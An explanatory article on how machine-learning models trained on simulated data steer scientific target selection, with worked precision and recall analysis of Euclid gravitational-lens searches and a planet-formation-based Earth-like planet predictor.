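# Steering scientific search with models trained on simulated data

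## How models trained on simulations come to choose what scientists examine

Target selection is the choice of which stars, materials or molecules receive scarce observing time or laboratory tests. Scientists have long based that choice on theory, experience and what their instruments could easily reach. In astronomy, materials science and drug discovery, they now often use a machine-learning model, a program that learns from examples to sort new cases into likely and unlikely finds. Such a model needs thousands of examples, but that many real ones seldom exist for the objects scientists most want to find. Research groups therefore produce examples with a simulator, a program that computes what a theory predicts. A model that learns wholly or mostly from simulator output is called a simulation-trained model. It scores real candidates, and scientists observe or test those with the highest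 scores.

### What a simulator computes

The Bern model is a simulator of planet formation. Each run starts with a young star, a disc of gas and small solid bodies around it, and 20 planetary seeds in the disc. According to *Earth-like planet predictor* (Davoult, Eltschinger and Alibert, 2025), the program follows the seeds for 20 million simulated years as they gather material, migrate, collide and sometimes throw one another out of the system. It then follows the surviving planets for 10 billion years as they cool and contract. Some inputs, such as the mass of the star, stay fixed within a set of runs. Others, such as the mass of the gas disc, vary at random within limits that observations support, so the runs produce varied planetary systems. The simulations take a lot of computing because the program has to advance in steps short enough to track the inner planets, which orbit far faster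 than the outer ones. *Machine Learning as a Transformative Tool for (Exo-)Planetary Science* (Davoult, Bickel and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of 1,000 systems, with 100 growing planets in each, took a million hours of processor time.

In materials science, the usual simulator computes a crystal's total energy from quantum mechanics. A chemist supplies the elements and the position of every atom, and the program solves an approximate form of the equations that govern the electrons, most often using density functional theory. If the same atoms would have a lower energy when divided among other known compounds, the crystal will tend to break down into those compounds. Otherwise, the crystal is stable according to the calculation.

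Molecular docking is a cruder calculation that chemists use for its speed. A docking program takes the three-dimensional structure of a protein, usually one with a role in disease, and tries a candidate molecule in many positions and shapes within the protein's binding site. It scores how well each placement fits and keeps the best. In *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*, Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues (2025) computed more than 493 trillion placements for a benchmark of 11 million molecules against each of eight proteins. That is between five and six million placements for each pairing of molecule and protein.

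Running such programs well takes skill, though this is changing. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that runs complex materials simulations from start to finish and is meant to let many more researchers use them.

### Why the training examples come from simulators

The search for Earth-like planets shows why real examples often make poor training data. By July 2024 astronomers knew of just under 5,000 planetary systems, but only 24 of them (0.5%) were known to contain an Earth-like planet as Davoult and colleagues define it. That is too few positive examples to train on, and the other systems are not reliable negatives. A small, cool planet barely disturbs its star, and the most productive detection methods usually miss it, so a system with no known Earth-like planet may well contain one.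 A model trained on these systems would partly learn which planets are easy to detect.

A simulation's output lists every planet in the simulated system. Researchers can hide the planets that a telescope would miss, give the model only the rest, and still know the right answer. Drawing on work with images of star-forming clouds, Offner (2026) likewise argues in *AI Reaches for the Stars* that simulations supply "reliable, labeled data" and, at least in theory, avoid the biases of people who label images by eye.

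Training a model on simulated examples can also save computation, even where a simulator could in principle examine every candidate directly. The model of Luttens and colleagues learns to predict which molecules would dock well, so it can quickly approximate the results of a slow docking program. Offner points out that models that replace a simulation need large sets of simulations to learn from, and these take a lot of computation to produce. Such models are therefore worthwhile only if the sets already exist or take less computation than a direct calculation. Docking easily meets this condition, because a model trained on a million docked molecules can then sift billions.

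Simulated labels, however, are exact only about the simulated world. The "virtual actives" in the docking study are molecules with good docking scores, and laboratory tests are needed to determine whether they bind to the protein. Offner praises labelled data but also stresses that simulations are approximations. The problem is worse in subjects such as star and planet formation, where scientists know the physical conditions poorly and cannot derive the whole process from first principles. These subjects also have among the fewest real examples to check simulations against. Researchers call the difference between a model's performance on simulated data and on real data the sim-to-real gap.

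### The steps of a guided search

The process has the same order in all three fields, although the names of the steps vary.

1. Simulate. Researchers run the simulator many times and label each result as a find or a non-find. In the docking benchmark, the best-scoring 1% of molecules counted as finds.
2. Train. The model learns to tell the two groups apart, and the researchers test it on simulated cases that they held back from training.
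3. Score real candidates. The model receives whatever scientists already know about each star, crystal or molecule and returns a score. Scoring is cheap, and this is where the scale of the search jumps: Luttens and colleagues went from one million docked molecules to a library of 3.5 billion, and cut the computing cost of the screen more than a thousandfold.
4. Rank the candidates and draw a line. People often step in here. In the docking study, chemists looked over the best candidates by eye before they ordered any.
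5. Spend the budget. A group has so many nights on a telescope, or money for so many syntheses, and it spends them on candidates above the line. The candidates below it wait, in many cases indefinitely.
6. Record the results. Confirmed finds and failures go into the discovery record, the stock of outcomes from which later models learn and by which scientists grade them.
7. Retrain and grade. Researchers compare the predictions with the outcomes, report how well the model did, and may add the new outcomes to its training data.

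The last step is the least settled in practice. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) writes that the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis in biomedicine is "still often anecdotal", and proposes that AI systems record which hypothesis led to each result.

### Four numbers for judging a search

Precision, which astronomers call purity, is the share of selected candidates that are real finds. Recall, which they call completeness, is the share of all real finds that the search selects. The false-positive rate is the share of non-finds that the model wrongly selects. People easily confuse it with the share of selected candidates that turn out wrong, which is one minus the precision. The base rate is the share of real finds among everything that could be examined. The invented counts below show one model's results on a simulated test set, where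 half the cases are finds, and in a real search, where one case in a hundred is.

| | Simulated test | Real search |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Finds among them | 5,000 | 100 |
| Finds the model selects | 3,000 | 60 |
| Non-finds the model selects | 50 | 99 |
| Base rate | 50% | 1% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 98% | 38% |

This model separates finds from non-finds exactly as well in the real search as in the test. Its recall and false-positive rate do not move. Its precision still falls from 98% to 38%, because the real search contains 9,900 non-finds, and 1% of that number outweighs the 60 finds. The relation is:

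precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Precision measured on simulated cases is a poor guide to precision in a real search until someone corrects it for the real base rate, which is unknown in many searches. Precision drops further if the model separates real cases less well than simulated ones.

Researchers can trade precision against recall by moving the cut-off in step 4. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision but misses more finds. Davoult and colleagues chose precision for their planet predictor because astronomers have many possible targets and little telescope time. They note that recall would be the better aim with plenty of time and few targets. Their choice is reasonable, but it limits what astronomers can learn from the search. An astronomer who observes the 159 selected stars in the right-hand column can count 60 finds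 and calculate the precision. The log does not include the 40 finds among the stars the model did not select, so the astronomer cannot calculate the recall.

### Analysing data and choosing which data to collect

This problem is less severe for many simulation-trained models because they work on data that already exist. Offner's group built a neural network that searches large sets of telescope observations and marks the bubbles and shells that young stars blow into the surrounding gas. Other astronomers use networks to search images from the Euclid space telescope for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose mass bends the light of objects behind them. These networks make mistakes, but the images stay in the archive, so another team can run a better model on them, or ask volunteers to inspect a random sample, and count what the first model missed.

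A model that selects targets determines which data scientists collect. If the Earth-like planet predictor ranks a star near the bottom and astronomers follow the ranking, nobody makes the long series of measurements that could reveal such a planet. The archive then contains nothing that contradicts the low score. The same holds for a molecule that no chemist makes because its docking score was poor, and for a crystal that a laboratory skips because its computed energy was too high. When the model ranks a bad candidate near the top, however, researchers test it and see it fail. The errors they see are therefore mostly wasted tests rather than missed discoveries. A group that tunes its model only on the errors it sees will tend to make the model more conservative.

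In practice the two uses overlap. A lens search starts as analysis of stored images, but once astronomers take its best candidates to a second telescope for confirmation, they are using the model's scores to allocate telescope time. For now, a person usually reviews the candidates before any are observed. Offner expects AI systems connected to the telescopes to make observing decisions directly, but only in "the distant future".

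### The case for guided search

The argument for accepting this risk begins with how little of any field scientists can examine. Chemists estimate that more than 10^60 drug-like molecules are possible. Luttens and colleagues report that suppliers stock about 13 million compounds and offer more than 70 billion made to order, and a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction of either. Planet searches are limited by time. An Earth-like planet may take a year or more to complete one orbit, so checking each star for one occupies an instrument for long stretches. Materials research has both problems. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the search for a new catalyst as a choice among a near-infinite number of structures, each costly to make and test, when many scientists already struggle to get enough hours at shared facilities.

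At the 1% base rate in the table, 159 randomly chosen stars would yield one or two finds, while the 159 chosen by the model yield 60. Even a model with 10% precision would be useful, since it would yield ten times as many finds per observation as random choice. But scientists working without a model do not search at random. They favour bright stars and familiar chemistry, which also leaves gaps. A fair comparison would be with the stars experts would otherwise have chosen, which is harder to measure than a comparison with chance.

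Some fields don't need this kind of help. Zitnik contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check candidate solutions so easily that researchers can generate huge numbers of them and check them all. Where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, researchers have to choose which candidates to test.

The queue for tests also seems to be growing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. These answers are self-reported, and Hall notes in *Why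 AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that recruiting through online panels may have overrepresented frequent AI users. The survey also covered AI tools of every kind, so the figures describe general pressure on laboratories and do not measure how many searches are steered by models trained on simulations.

Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not assess the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, but guessed that many deserve a test. Gamble observes that a laboratory with limited capacity has to choose from a growing list of plausible ideas. Codreanu suggested using more AI to score each hypothesis on feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh an easy, modest experiment against an expensive one that might fail.

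## How much performance is lost between simulated and real data

To measure how much performance a model trained on simulations loses on real data, researchers need many real cases with known answers, which they usually lack. The best-measured exception is the search for strong gravitational lenses with the Euclid space telescope. Astronomers trained networks on simulated lenses, used them to search real images, and then had people inspect more than 100,000 of those images. This identified enough real lenses and non-lenses to test the same network on both simulated and real data.

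### What a lens looks like and how astronomers simulate one

A massive galaxy bends the light of a galaxy almost exactly behind it, so the farther galaxy appears as arcs, multiple images or a full ring. Astronomers use these shapes to measure the mass of the nearer galaxy, including its dark matter. *The revolution in strong lensing discoveries from Euclid* (Lines, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that roughly one massive galaxy in 10,000 acts as a strong lens. The typical ring has a radius of 0.4 arcseconds, which is too small for most ground-based telescopes to resolve. Euclid can resolve it, and should image 1.5 billion galaxies and more than 100,000 lenses. People can't look through 1.5 billion images, so a network has to choose which ones they see.

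Before Euclid's first large release of images, astronomers knew of about 200 real lenses in its data. Lines, Collett and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* that a deep network typically needs 10,000 to 100,000 training examples, and that even one already trained on similar images needs around 1,000. Astronomers therefore used simulations to supply the missing examples.

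The simulators start from a real Euclid image of an ordinary galaxy. They assign the galaxy a mass, either from the measured speeds of its stars or by matching it to a similar galaxy in a large simulation of the universe. They then place a second galaxy behind it, taken from a Hubble image or built from smooth patches of light. They compute how the mass would bend the second galaxy's light, blur the resulting arcs as the telescope would, and add them to the original image. The lens galaxy, its neighbours and most of the camera noise are therefore real. The resulting images look convincing to people.

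### Three causes of the gap

A network that does well on such images can still do badly on the sky, for three reasons.

Real inputs are distributed differently from the training data. The non-lenses in the training set came from an earlier inspection of massive galaxies and included far more spirals and rings than the survey does. In the survey, one of the main sources of false alarms was elongated galaxies that happen to lie around an elliptical galaxy and look like arcs.

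Real lenses also differ from simulated ones. One group chose galaxies with fast-moving stars for its simulations. Such galaxies are heavy, so the simulated rings were larger than usual and easier to spot. Most of the simulated lens galaxies were luminous red galaxies, a massive and mostly elliptical type, but the search of real data found 30 to 40 lenses that were disc galaxies.

The network may also learn artefacts of the simulation, such as a noise pattern or the direction of the blur in the painted arcs, because training rewards the use of any feature that separates the two sets of images. In 2017 Jacobs and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of simulated lens. Each network excelled on the kind it was trained on, did worse on the other, and transferred poorly to real images. Painting arcs onto real galaxies limits this problem, because artefacts can then come only from the arcs or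 the choice of galaxies.

Training on more representative non-lenses helps when the mix of inputs is the problem. Better simulations help when real lenses look different from simulated ones, but artefacts that people can't see are hard to remove.

### The same network on simulated and real lenses

In *From simulations to sky*, Lines, Collett and colleagues (2025) measured the gap using Zoobot, an image-recognition network already trained on around 100 million volunteer classifications of galaxy shapes. They retrained its last three blocks of layers to tell gravitational lenses from non-lenses, using 80% of 14,794 simulated lenses and 80% of about 5,000 non-lenses classified by people. They kept the remaining 20% of each as the simulated test set.

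They tested on real data from Euclid's first quick release, a week of observations covering 63 square degrees, in which the earlier search had found 497 good lens candidates. They set aside 110 of these for the test and added 30,000 randomly selected non-lenses. They repeated the training ten times from different random starting points, and the ± values below show how much the results varied.

AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, is the probability that a randomly chosen lens scores higher than a randomly chosen non-lens. It is 1 for a perfect network and 0.5 for random guessing. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated here at the cut-off that maximizes it.

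| | Trained and tested on simulated lenses | Trained on simulated lenses, tested on real ones | Trained on simulated and real data, tested on real lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.999 | 0.941 ± 0.016 | 0.969 ± 0.009 |
| F1 | 0.993 ± 0.001 | 0.374 ± 0.065 | 0.651 ± 0.029 |
| Precision at 50% recall | 1.000 | 0.236 ± 0.101 | 0.838 ± 0.068 |
| Precision at 90% recall | 1.000 | 0.031 ± 0.005 | 0.048 ± 0.036 |
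| Precision at 100% recall | 0.910 ± 0.051 | 0.0056 ± 0.0002 | 0.0062 ± 0.0013 |

The network trained on simulated lenses recovered up to 92% of the simulated test lenses with no false positives. On real images, its precision was 24% at the cut-off where it found half the lenses, and about 3% at the cut-off where it found 90% of them.

The original search had similar results. A version of Zoobot trained on simulated lenses ranked about a million objects. Lines and colleagues counted 163 good candidates among its top 1,000, a precision of 16%. The top 20,000 contained 406 of the 497 lenses, a precision of 2%.

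### Why a tiny false-positive rate is ruinous

The quick-release search covered 1,086,554 objects and found 497 lenses, or about one lens for every 2,200 non-lenses. Dividing the earlier precision formula through by the base rate gives a version suited to rare objects, where TPR is the true-positive rate (another name for recall) and FPR is the false-positive rate:

precision = TPR ÷ (TPR + 2200 × FPR)

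Suppose there are about 2,200 non-lenses for every lens, and a network finds half the lenses and wrongly selects 1% of the non-lenses. Its precision is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 22), or about 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises the precision to 19%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to 69%. To reach 90%, the network can wrongly select no more than about one non-lens in 40,000.

The network rejected nearly all non-lenses despite its low precision. By the formula, a precision of 24% at 50% recall implies a false-positive rate of about 0.07%, or about 22 of the 30,000 non-lenses in the test. At 90% recall, the false-positive rate was about 1.3%, or roughly 380 non-lenses.

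Part of the drop in precision from 100% on simulated data to 24% on real data comes from the base rate. The simulated test contained only about 1,000 non-lenses and roughly three times as many lenses, and its precision figures appear to reflect that mix. The real-data figures assume 2,200 non-lenses per lens. At a false-positive rate of 0.07%, a network would misclassify on average less than one of 1,000 non-lenses, so the simulated test was too small to reveal a false-positive rate that low.

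A large gap remains after allowing for this. At 90% recall, the false-positive rate on real data would produce about 13 errors in 1,000 non-lenses, while the network made none in the simulated test. The AUC, which does not depend on the mix, also fell. The chance that a random non-lens outscores a random lens rose from about 1 in 1,100 on simulated data to about 1 in 17 on real data.

The two tests also define a lens differently. In the simulated test, a program created the lenses by bending the light, while in the real test, experts judged from the images which objects were definite (grade A) or probable (grade B) lenses. Most of the real lenses have no spectrum to confirm them, and Lines and colleagues left 585 doubtful cases out of the test. They warn that the two results are not directly comparable, because errors in the experts' labels account for some of the apparent loss. The real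 test could also understate the loss, because networks had first picked out most of the known lenses, so lenses that networks tend to miss are probably scarce in it.

Because there are only 110 real lenses, the results also depend on which fifth of them happens to be used for testing. The results varied more between fifths than between random restarts, so the ± values understate the uncertainty. The fifth used for the table was harder than average.

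### What real examples fixed

The team then added the rest of the quick-release data to the simulations. This gave them 387 real lenses, each in four rotations, and nearly 90,000 real non-lenses, most of which networks had ranked highly and people had rejected. Precision at 50% recall rose from 24% to 84%. The team projects that in a survey on Euclid's scale, people could find the same number of lenses by inspecting a tenth as many images, or find 25–30% more lenses with the same planned effort. About half the gain came from the first fifth of the added data.

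At 90% recall, precision rose only from 3% to 5%, a change smaller than its uncertainty, and at full recall it stayed at 0.6%. Real examples removed false positives from the top of the ranking but helped little with the lenses that were hardest for the network to identify. The 84% figure is imprecise because it corresponds to only one or two false positives among the 30,000 non-lenses, but the fall from about 22 is too large to be explained by chance in which non-lenses were chosen.

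To find the cause of the loss, Lines and colleagues added the real lenses and the real non-lenses to the training data separately. Adding the lenses raised the share of discoverable lenses by roughly 20%, and adding the non-lenses raised it by 5–10%. Most of the loss therefore came from what the network had learned about lenses from simulations, and less from unfamiliar non-lenses.

That leaves open whether the simulated lenses were unrepresentative or carried artefacts. The team mapped the network's internal representations of the images, with similar representations placed close together. Real lenses fell between the simulated lenses and the non-lenses. Many simulated lenses clustered farthest from the non-lenses, among bright, complete rings, while real ones more often had faint, broken arcs. This favours the explanation that the simulations were too clean, but artefacts could also have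 separated the simulated arcs from the real ones.

Training only on the real quick-release data gave an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for the earlier data with simulated lenses and 0.65 for the combination. The real lenses were accurate examples, but there were few of them, and the simulated lenses covered more combinations of size, brightness and shape.

The experiments also showed that AUC can be misleading for this search. In one comparison, adding the real non-lenses lowered AUC from 0.965 to 0.942 but improved the network's performance in the part of the ranking that people could inspect. AUC counts the whole ranking equally. In Euclid's next release, people would have to look at about 3 million images to get through a tenth of the non-lenses, and the ranking below that point doesn't affect the search.

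### How to combine simulated and real data

Adding real examples to the training data can make a network worse. Vincken, Rojas and colleagues (2026) found this with *AstroVink*, a vision transformer. Trained on simulated lenses, it reached about 99% precision and recall in cross-validation on the same kind of data. On the real test set that Lines and colleagues had used, it ranked 88 of the 110 lenses among its top 500 objects. After the team retrained it on 380 real lenses and 4,726 rejected lookalikes, it found fewer lenses than before. The new training had overwritten what the network learned from the simulations, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

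To address this, they replaced the simulated data with real data a tenth at a time, kept the first eight of the network's twelve blocks fixed, and changed the training objective to give more weight to examples the network misclassified. The new version ranked all 110 lenses in its top 500. That list also included 390 non-lenses out of 30,000, which means a precision of about 3% at the survey's base rate. This is low, but about five times Zoobot's precision at full recall.

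Simpler schemes have worked for other teams. *LenNet* (2026) fine-tuned a simulation-trained model, which also locates lenses within larger images, on two sets of real images, one of 400 and one of 720. For Euclid's first major data release, published in November 2026, Fogliardi, Holloway and colleagues (2026) tried a ten-step transition in *Enhancing deep-learning models* and found that two steps, training on simulated lenses and then on real ones, worked as well or better.

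Their test was much larger, with 15,070 real lenses and about 20,000 random non-lenses. They counted each non-lens as 3,300, giving about 4,400 non-lenses per lens, roughly the proportion in the full release. The table shows the precision of their network for visible-light images. All three versions were trained on real non-lenses but on different kinds of lenses.

| Lenses used in training | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 75% recall | Precision at 90% recall |
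|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 20% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| Real only | 16% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Simulated, then real | 69% | 25% | 3.4% |

The weights make the first column less reliable than it looks. The 69% corresponds to one false positive among the 20,000 non-lenses, the 20% to nine and the 16% to twelve. The last column is based on hundreds of errors, and there adding real lenses after the simulated ones cut false positives from about 460 to 120. This is strong evidence that the combination helps.

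The two Euclid studies differ on how well real data work alone. In the quick-release study, real data alone outperformed the older training data. In the later study, real lenses alone did slightly worse than simulated lenses at each level of recall in the table. One likely reason is that the later version with simulated lenses already had realistic lookalikes among its non-lenses. Fogliardi and colleagues also used a much larger network and retrained all of it, which may require more than the 1,478 real lenses they had.

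On the full release, their final pair of networks ranked about 67 million images, and the top 70,000 or so contained 11,256 lenses, roughly one in six. The pair was one of five systems in the search. Vincken, Lines and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning machine learning* that most of the systems trained on a mixture of real and simulated lenses, and that their AUCs still ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 on a separate calibration area. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* that the whole search, in which volunteers and then experts checked the networks' selections, produced about 15,000 candidates. They estimate that it recovered 73% of the definite lenses in the area, but only 34% of the definite and probable lenses combined. The missing lenses are probably fainter and more ambiguous.

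### When there are no real examples to add

All these repairs need labelled real finds, and some searches have hardly any. Domain adaptation methods adapt a model trained on one kind of data to work on another, and some need only unlabelled real data. Lines and colleagues suggest one such method, the domain-adversarial neural network, for future lens searches. It has shared layers that extract features from each image, and two outputs. One output is trained on labelled simulated images to distinguish lenses from non-lenses. The other is trained to distinguish simulated images from real ones. Training adjusts the shared layers to make the first output more accurate and the second less accurate. If this works, the network keeps only features that occur in both kinds of image and discards artefacts specific to the simulations.

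Astronomers have used the method successfully to classify clouds of glowing gas, but it does not always improve results on real data. *A machine-learning search for dual and lensed AGN at sub-arcsec separations* (2025) describes a related Euclid search for pairs and lensed images of active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of galaxies where a black hole is drawing in gas. The team got the network to represent simulated and real images similarly, but the number of false positives on real data did not fall.

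Giving simulated and real data similar features does not guarantee that a model will label the real data correctly. Half of a simulated training set may be targets, the objects being searched for, while the real data contain almost none. Matching the features of the two sets overall can then make ordinary real objects resemble simulated targets. The team knew its attempt at this had not helped only because people had inspected the real candidates and labelled the false positives.

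## Choosing stars with a planet-formation model

The teams searching for lenses could improve their networks because they had hundreds of real lenses for training and testing. Astronomers looking for planets like Earth had only 24 known systems to learn from, so Davoult and colleagues trained and tested their predictor on simulated systems alone, then used it to pick 44 promising systems from 1,567 real ones. (Their abstract mentions eight, but the body of the paper and its list of systems give 44.)

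### How the simulator builds planets

The Bern model assumes that planets grow by core accretion. Small solid bodies collect into a core, and a core of about ten Earth masses can pull in gas fast enough to become a giant planet. As *The formation of planetary systems* (Kessler, Weder and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model computes how the gas disc spreads and drains onto the star, how fast each growing planet gathers solids and gas, and how the disc's gravity moves planets to new orbits. A separate routine tracks the planets' gravitational pull on one another.

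The program takes shortcuts to limit the computing time of each run. It treats the disc as a series of rings and ignores variation around each ring. In the training runs, every small solid body has a radius of 300 metres. The program stops computing the planets' pull on one another after 20 million simulated years. The training runs also assume that friction within the gas drives it inward, whereas in recent theory magnetised winds cause much of that inward flow.

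Davoult and colleagues used 24,365 simulated systems around stars of the Sun's mass, 14,559 around stars half as massive and 14,958 around stars a fifth as massive. They trained a separate model on each group.

### What counts as Earth-like and what counts as visible

For this search, an Earth-like planet has between 0.5 and 3 times Earth's mass and an equilibrium temperature between 160 and 510 kelvin. The equilibrium temperature is the temperature a planet would have if starlight alone heated it and no atmosphere trapped the heat:

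T = 279 K × L^(1/4) ÷ a^(1/2)

Here L is the star's luminosity relative to the Sun's, and a is the planet's distance from the star in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun. The formula gives 279 K for Earth and 328 K for Venus, so Venus counts as Earth-like although its surface is hot enough to melt lead. The broad definition gave the team more positive examples to train on, but it also makes a correct prediction weak evidence that a planet could support life.

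To decide which simulated planets to hide from the predictor, the team used the radial-velocity method as a guide. A planet's gravity makes its star move back and forth, and a spectrograph measures the star's speed towards or away from Earth. The size of the signal, in metres per second, is:

K = 0.64 × m ÷ (P^(1/3) × M^(2/3))

where m is the planet's mass in Earth masses, P its orbital period in days and M the star's mass in solar masses. Earth's pull on the Sun gives 0.09 m/s. Davoult and colleagues counted a planet as visible if its signal exceeded a cut-off, which they set at the strongest signal they expected from any Earth-like planet in the group. The cut-offs were 0.43 m/s for Sun-like stars, 0.76 m/s for stars of half the Sun's mass and 1.55 m/s for the smallest stars. This hid the Earth-like planets and left every planet above the cut-off in view, which is more than most real surveys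 achieve.

The team dropped systems that had no visible planets left. This raised the share of hosts, meaning systems with at least one Earth-like planet, from 60% to 75% among Sun-like stars. Among the smallest stars, the share fell from 40% to 14% in the test data, which implies that most of their Earth-like planets were in systems with no visible planets.

The predictor is a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees. Each tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions, at most five deep, and votes on whether the system is a host. The trees differ because each one learns from a different sample of the simulated systems. They use only three facts about a system:

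- the mass of the innermost visible planet
- the orbital period of that planet
- the arrangement of the visible planets, in one of five classes, such as a single planet, several planets all below 20 Earth masses, or a mix in which mass increases with distance

In the simulations, Earth-like planets mostly form alongside other light planets. A giant near the star suggests that a heavy planet migrated inward and cleared the temperate orbits. An innermost planet very close to the star suggests that all the planets moved inward. The forest learned these patterns, and the team selected a system only if more than 90% of the trees predicted an Earth-like planet.

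### What the 99% precision measures

On the Sun-like systems held back for testing, the forest gave these results at the 90% threshold:

| | Hosts | Non-hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 2,501 | 18 |
| Not selected | 544 | 1,011 |

The precision is 2,501 out of 2,519, or 99%. The recall is 82%, and the false-positive rate is 18 out of 1,029, or 1.7%. But three-quarters of the test systems were hosts, so random selection would have had a precision of 75%.

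The University of Bern's press release, *Where to find the next Earth*, presented the result under the heading "99% accuracy of the new model". Accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are right. By that measure the forest scored 86% on Sun-like stars and 33% on stars of half the Sun's mass, where it found only 180 of 1,544 hosts. Its precision on these lighter stars was also 99%. The team had aimed for precision, so the low accuracy isn't a defect by their standard, but a reader of the heading would expect 99% of the model's answers to be right.

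The next table applies the precision formula to real searches with different shares of hosts. Recall is 82% throughout, and the columns differ in how often the forest wrongly selects a non-host.

| Share of stars that are hosts | Precision at 1.7% false positives | Precision at 5% | Precision at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99% | 98% | 92% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 25% | 94% | 85% | 58% |
| 10% | 84% | 65% | 31% |

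If hosts are as common as in the simulated test, the forest's precision is still 92% with eleven times as many false positives. If 10% of stars are hosts, the same increase in false positives lowers precision from 84% to 31%. High precision on the simulated test is therefore weak evidence about how well the forest recognises non-hosts.

A 10% base rate is possible. *Earth-like planets hosting systems* (Davoult, Alibert and Mishra, 2024) cites estimates from below 0.27 to 0.88 Earth-like planets per star in the habitable zone, with large uncertainties. The paper's simulated Sun-like hosts have about three Earth-like planets each. If real hosts do too, about 9% of stars would be hosts at 0.27 planets per star, and 28% at 0.88. This conversion is rough, and the share would be higher for the predictor, which uses a wider temperature range than the habitable zone.

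A false-positive rate of 20% is also plausible. The forest had that rate on simulated Sun-like systems when a simple majority of trees was enough to select a system. The low rate of 1.7% depends on the trees rarely agreeing to select a non-host, and nobody has measured how often they agree to select real non-hosts.

### Why so few Sun-like stars passed

The share of systems that the forest selects can be computed without labels, so it is one way to compare the simulated and real data. The real systems in the table are those on the final list.

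| Mass of the star | Simulated systems selected | Real systems selected |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-like | 2,519 of 4,074 (62%) | 7 of 1,025 (0.7%) |
| About half the Sun's | 182 of 2,033 (9%) | 19 of 342 (6%) |
| About a fifth of the Sun's | 17 of 973 (2%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |

The forest selected real Sun-like stars about ninety times less often than simulated ones. A shortage of Earth-like planets can't explain this by itself. Even if none of the 1,025 real stars had such a planet, the forest would have selected about 18 of them at the simulated false-positive rate, but it selected only 7.

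Part of the difference comes from binary stars. The team removed them because the Bern model simulates only single stars, which reduced the list from 51 systems to 44. Even if all seven removed systems were Sun-like, the forest would have selected only 14 such stars, still below 18.

The catalogue probably explains most of the rest. It lists planets whose masses astronomers have measured, and around Sun-like stars these are often giants, because giants give the strongest signals. Only 19% of the simulated Sun-like systems contain a giant. In the Bern model, a giant is a sign that a system has no Earth-like planet, so the forest may be right to reject most of the catalogue stars. If so, the real non-hosts are easier to recognise than the simulated ones, and the false-positive rate on them could be lower than 1.7%, which would raise precision. But the base rate among the catalogue stars would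 also be lower, which would reduce precision, and it is unclear from the selection rate which effect is larger.

Stars of about a fifth of the Sun's mass differ from their simulations in the other direction, with real ones passing about five times as often as simulated ones. If the forest worked on them as it did in the test, about 75% of the real stars would have to be hosts, compared with 14% of the simulated systems. The known planets of such stars are mostly small, which favours a yes vote. But the forest selected only 17 systems in the test for this group, 16 of them correctly, so the test gives only weak support for the 18 real systems on the list.

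The forest can also select a star because some of the star's known planets are missing from its input. HIP 41378 is a Sun-like star with a 97% vote, the highest in its group. Four of its known planets have a measured radius but no precise mass, so the forest could not use them. Davoult and colleagues note that the forest would not have classed the star as a host if those masses had been available.

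At least 11 of the 44 systems raise a similar problem because astronomers found them by microlensing. In this method, a star passes in front of a more distant one and briefly magnifies its light, and a planet adds a short extra flash. Microlensing is most sensitive to planets far from the star and often misses close ones, so the "innermost visible planet" in such a system may have undetected planets inside its orbit. For the simulated systems, by contrast, the team gave the forest every planet above the cut-off.

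The team also checked whether each selected system had room for another planet. Planets that are too close together disturb each other's orbits, so the team calculated where an extra planet could orbit stably. They found room for an Earth-like planet in 42 of the 44 systems and presented this as evidence that the model works. It would be better evidence if they had also reported how many of the rejected systems had room, because a system with one light planet has plenty of room for another whether or not one exists.

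### Where the simulated planets differ from real ones

Davoult and colleagues say that their results depend on the Bern model. Emsenhuber, Mordasini and colleagues (2025) tested that model against a radial-velocity survey of 822 nearby stars in *The New Generation Planetary Population Synthesis (NGPPS)*. They took 822 simulated systems at a time, viewed each from a random direction and kept only the planets that the survey would probably have detected. They then compared these with the planets the survey found.

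The simulations reproduced several features of the survey. They produced two main groups of planets, small ones close in and giants farther out, and the right average number of detected planets per system with planets, about 1.6. The comparison also found these misfits:

- The simulations produced about 70% too many detectable planets.
- The simulated planets orbited too close to their stars.
- Giants made up too large a share, by about 40%.
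- The simulated orbits were too nearly circular, with a median eccentricity of 0.07, where the survey found 0.15.

Changing the model's settings made the masses match better but could not correct the masses and distances at the same time. Emsenhuber and colleagues conclude that the model probably lacks some physical processes.

An excess of simulated planets raises the base rate, which inflates the 99% figure but need not spoil the forest's ranking of stars. The errors in distance are more worrying, because the forest uses the innermost planet's orbit to help predict what lies farther out. If the simulated planets migrate too far inward, the forest may have learned to draw the wrong conclusion from a given orbital period. The model also produces too weak a link between super-Earths (planets a few times Earth's mass) and distant giants in the same system, and the forest relies on this kind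 of link between planets.

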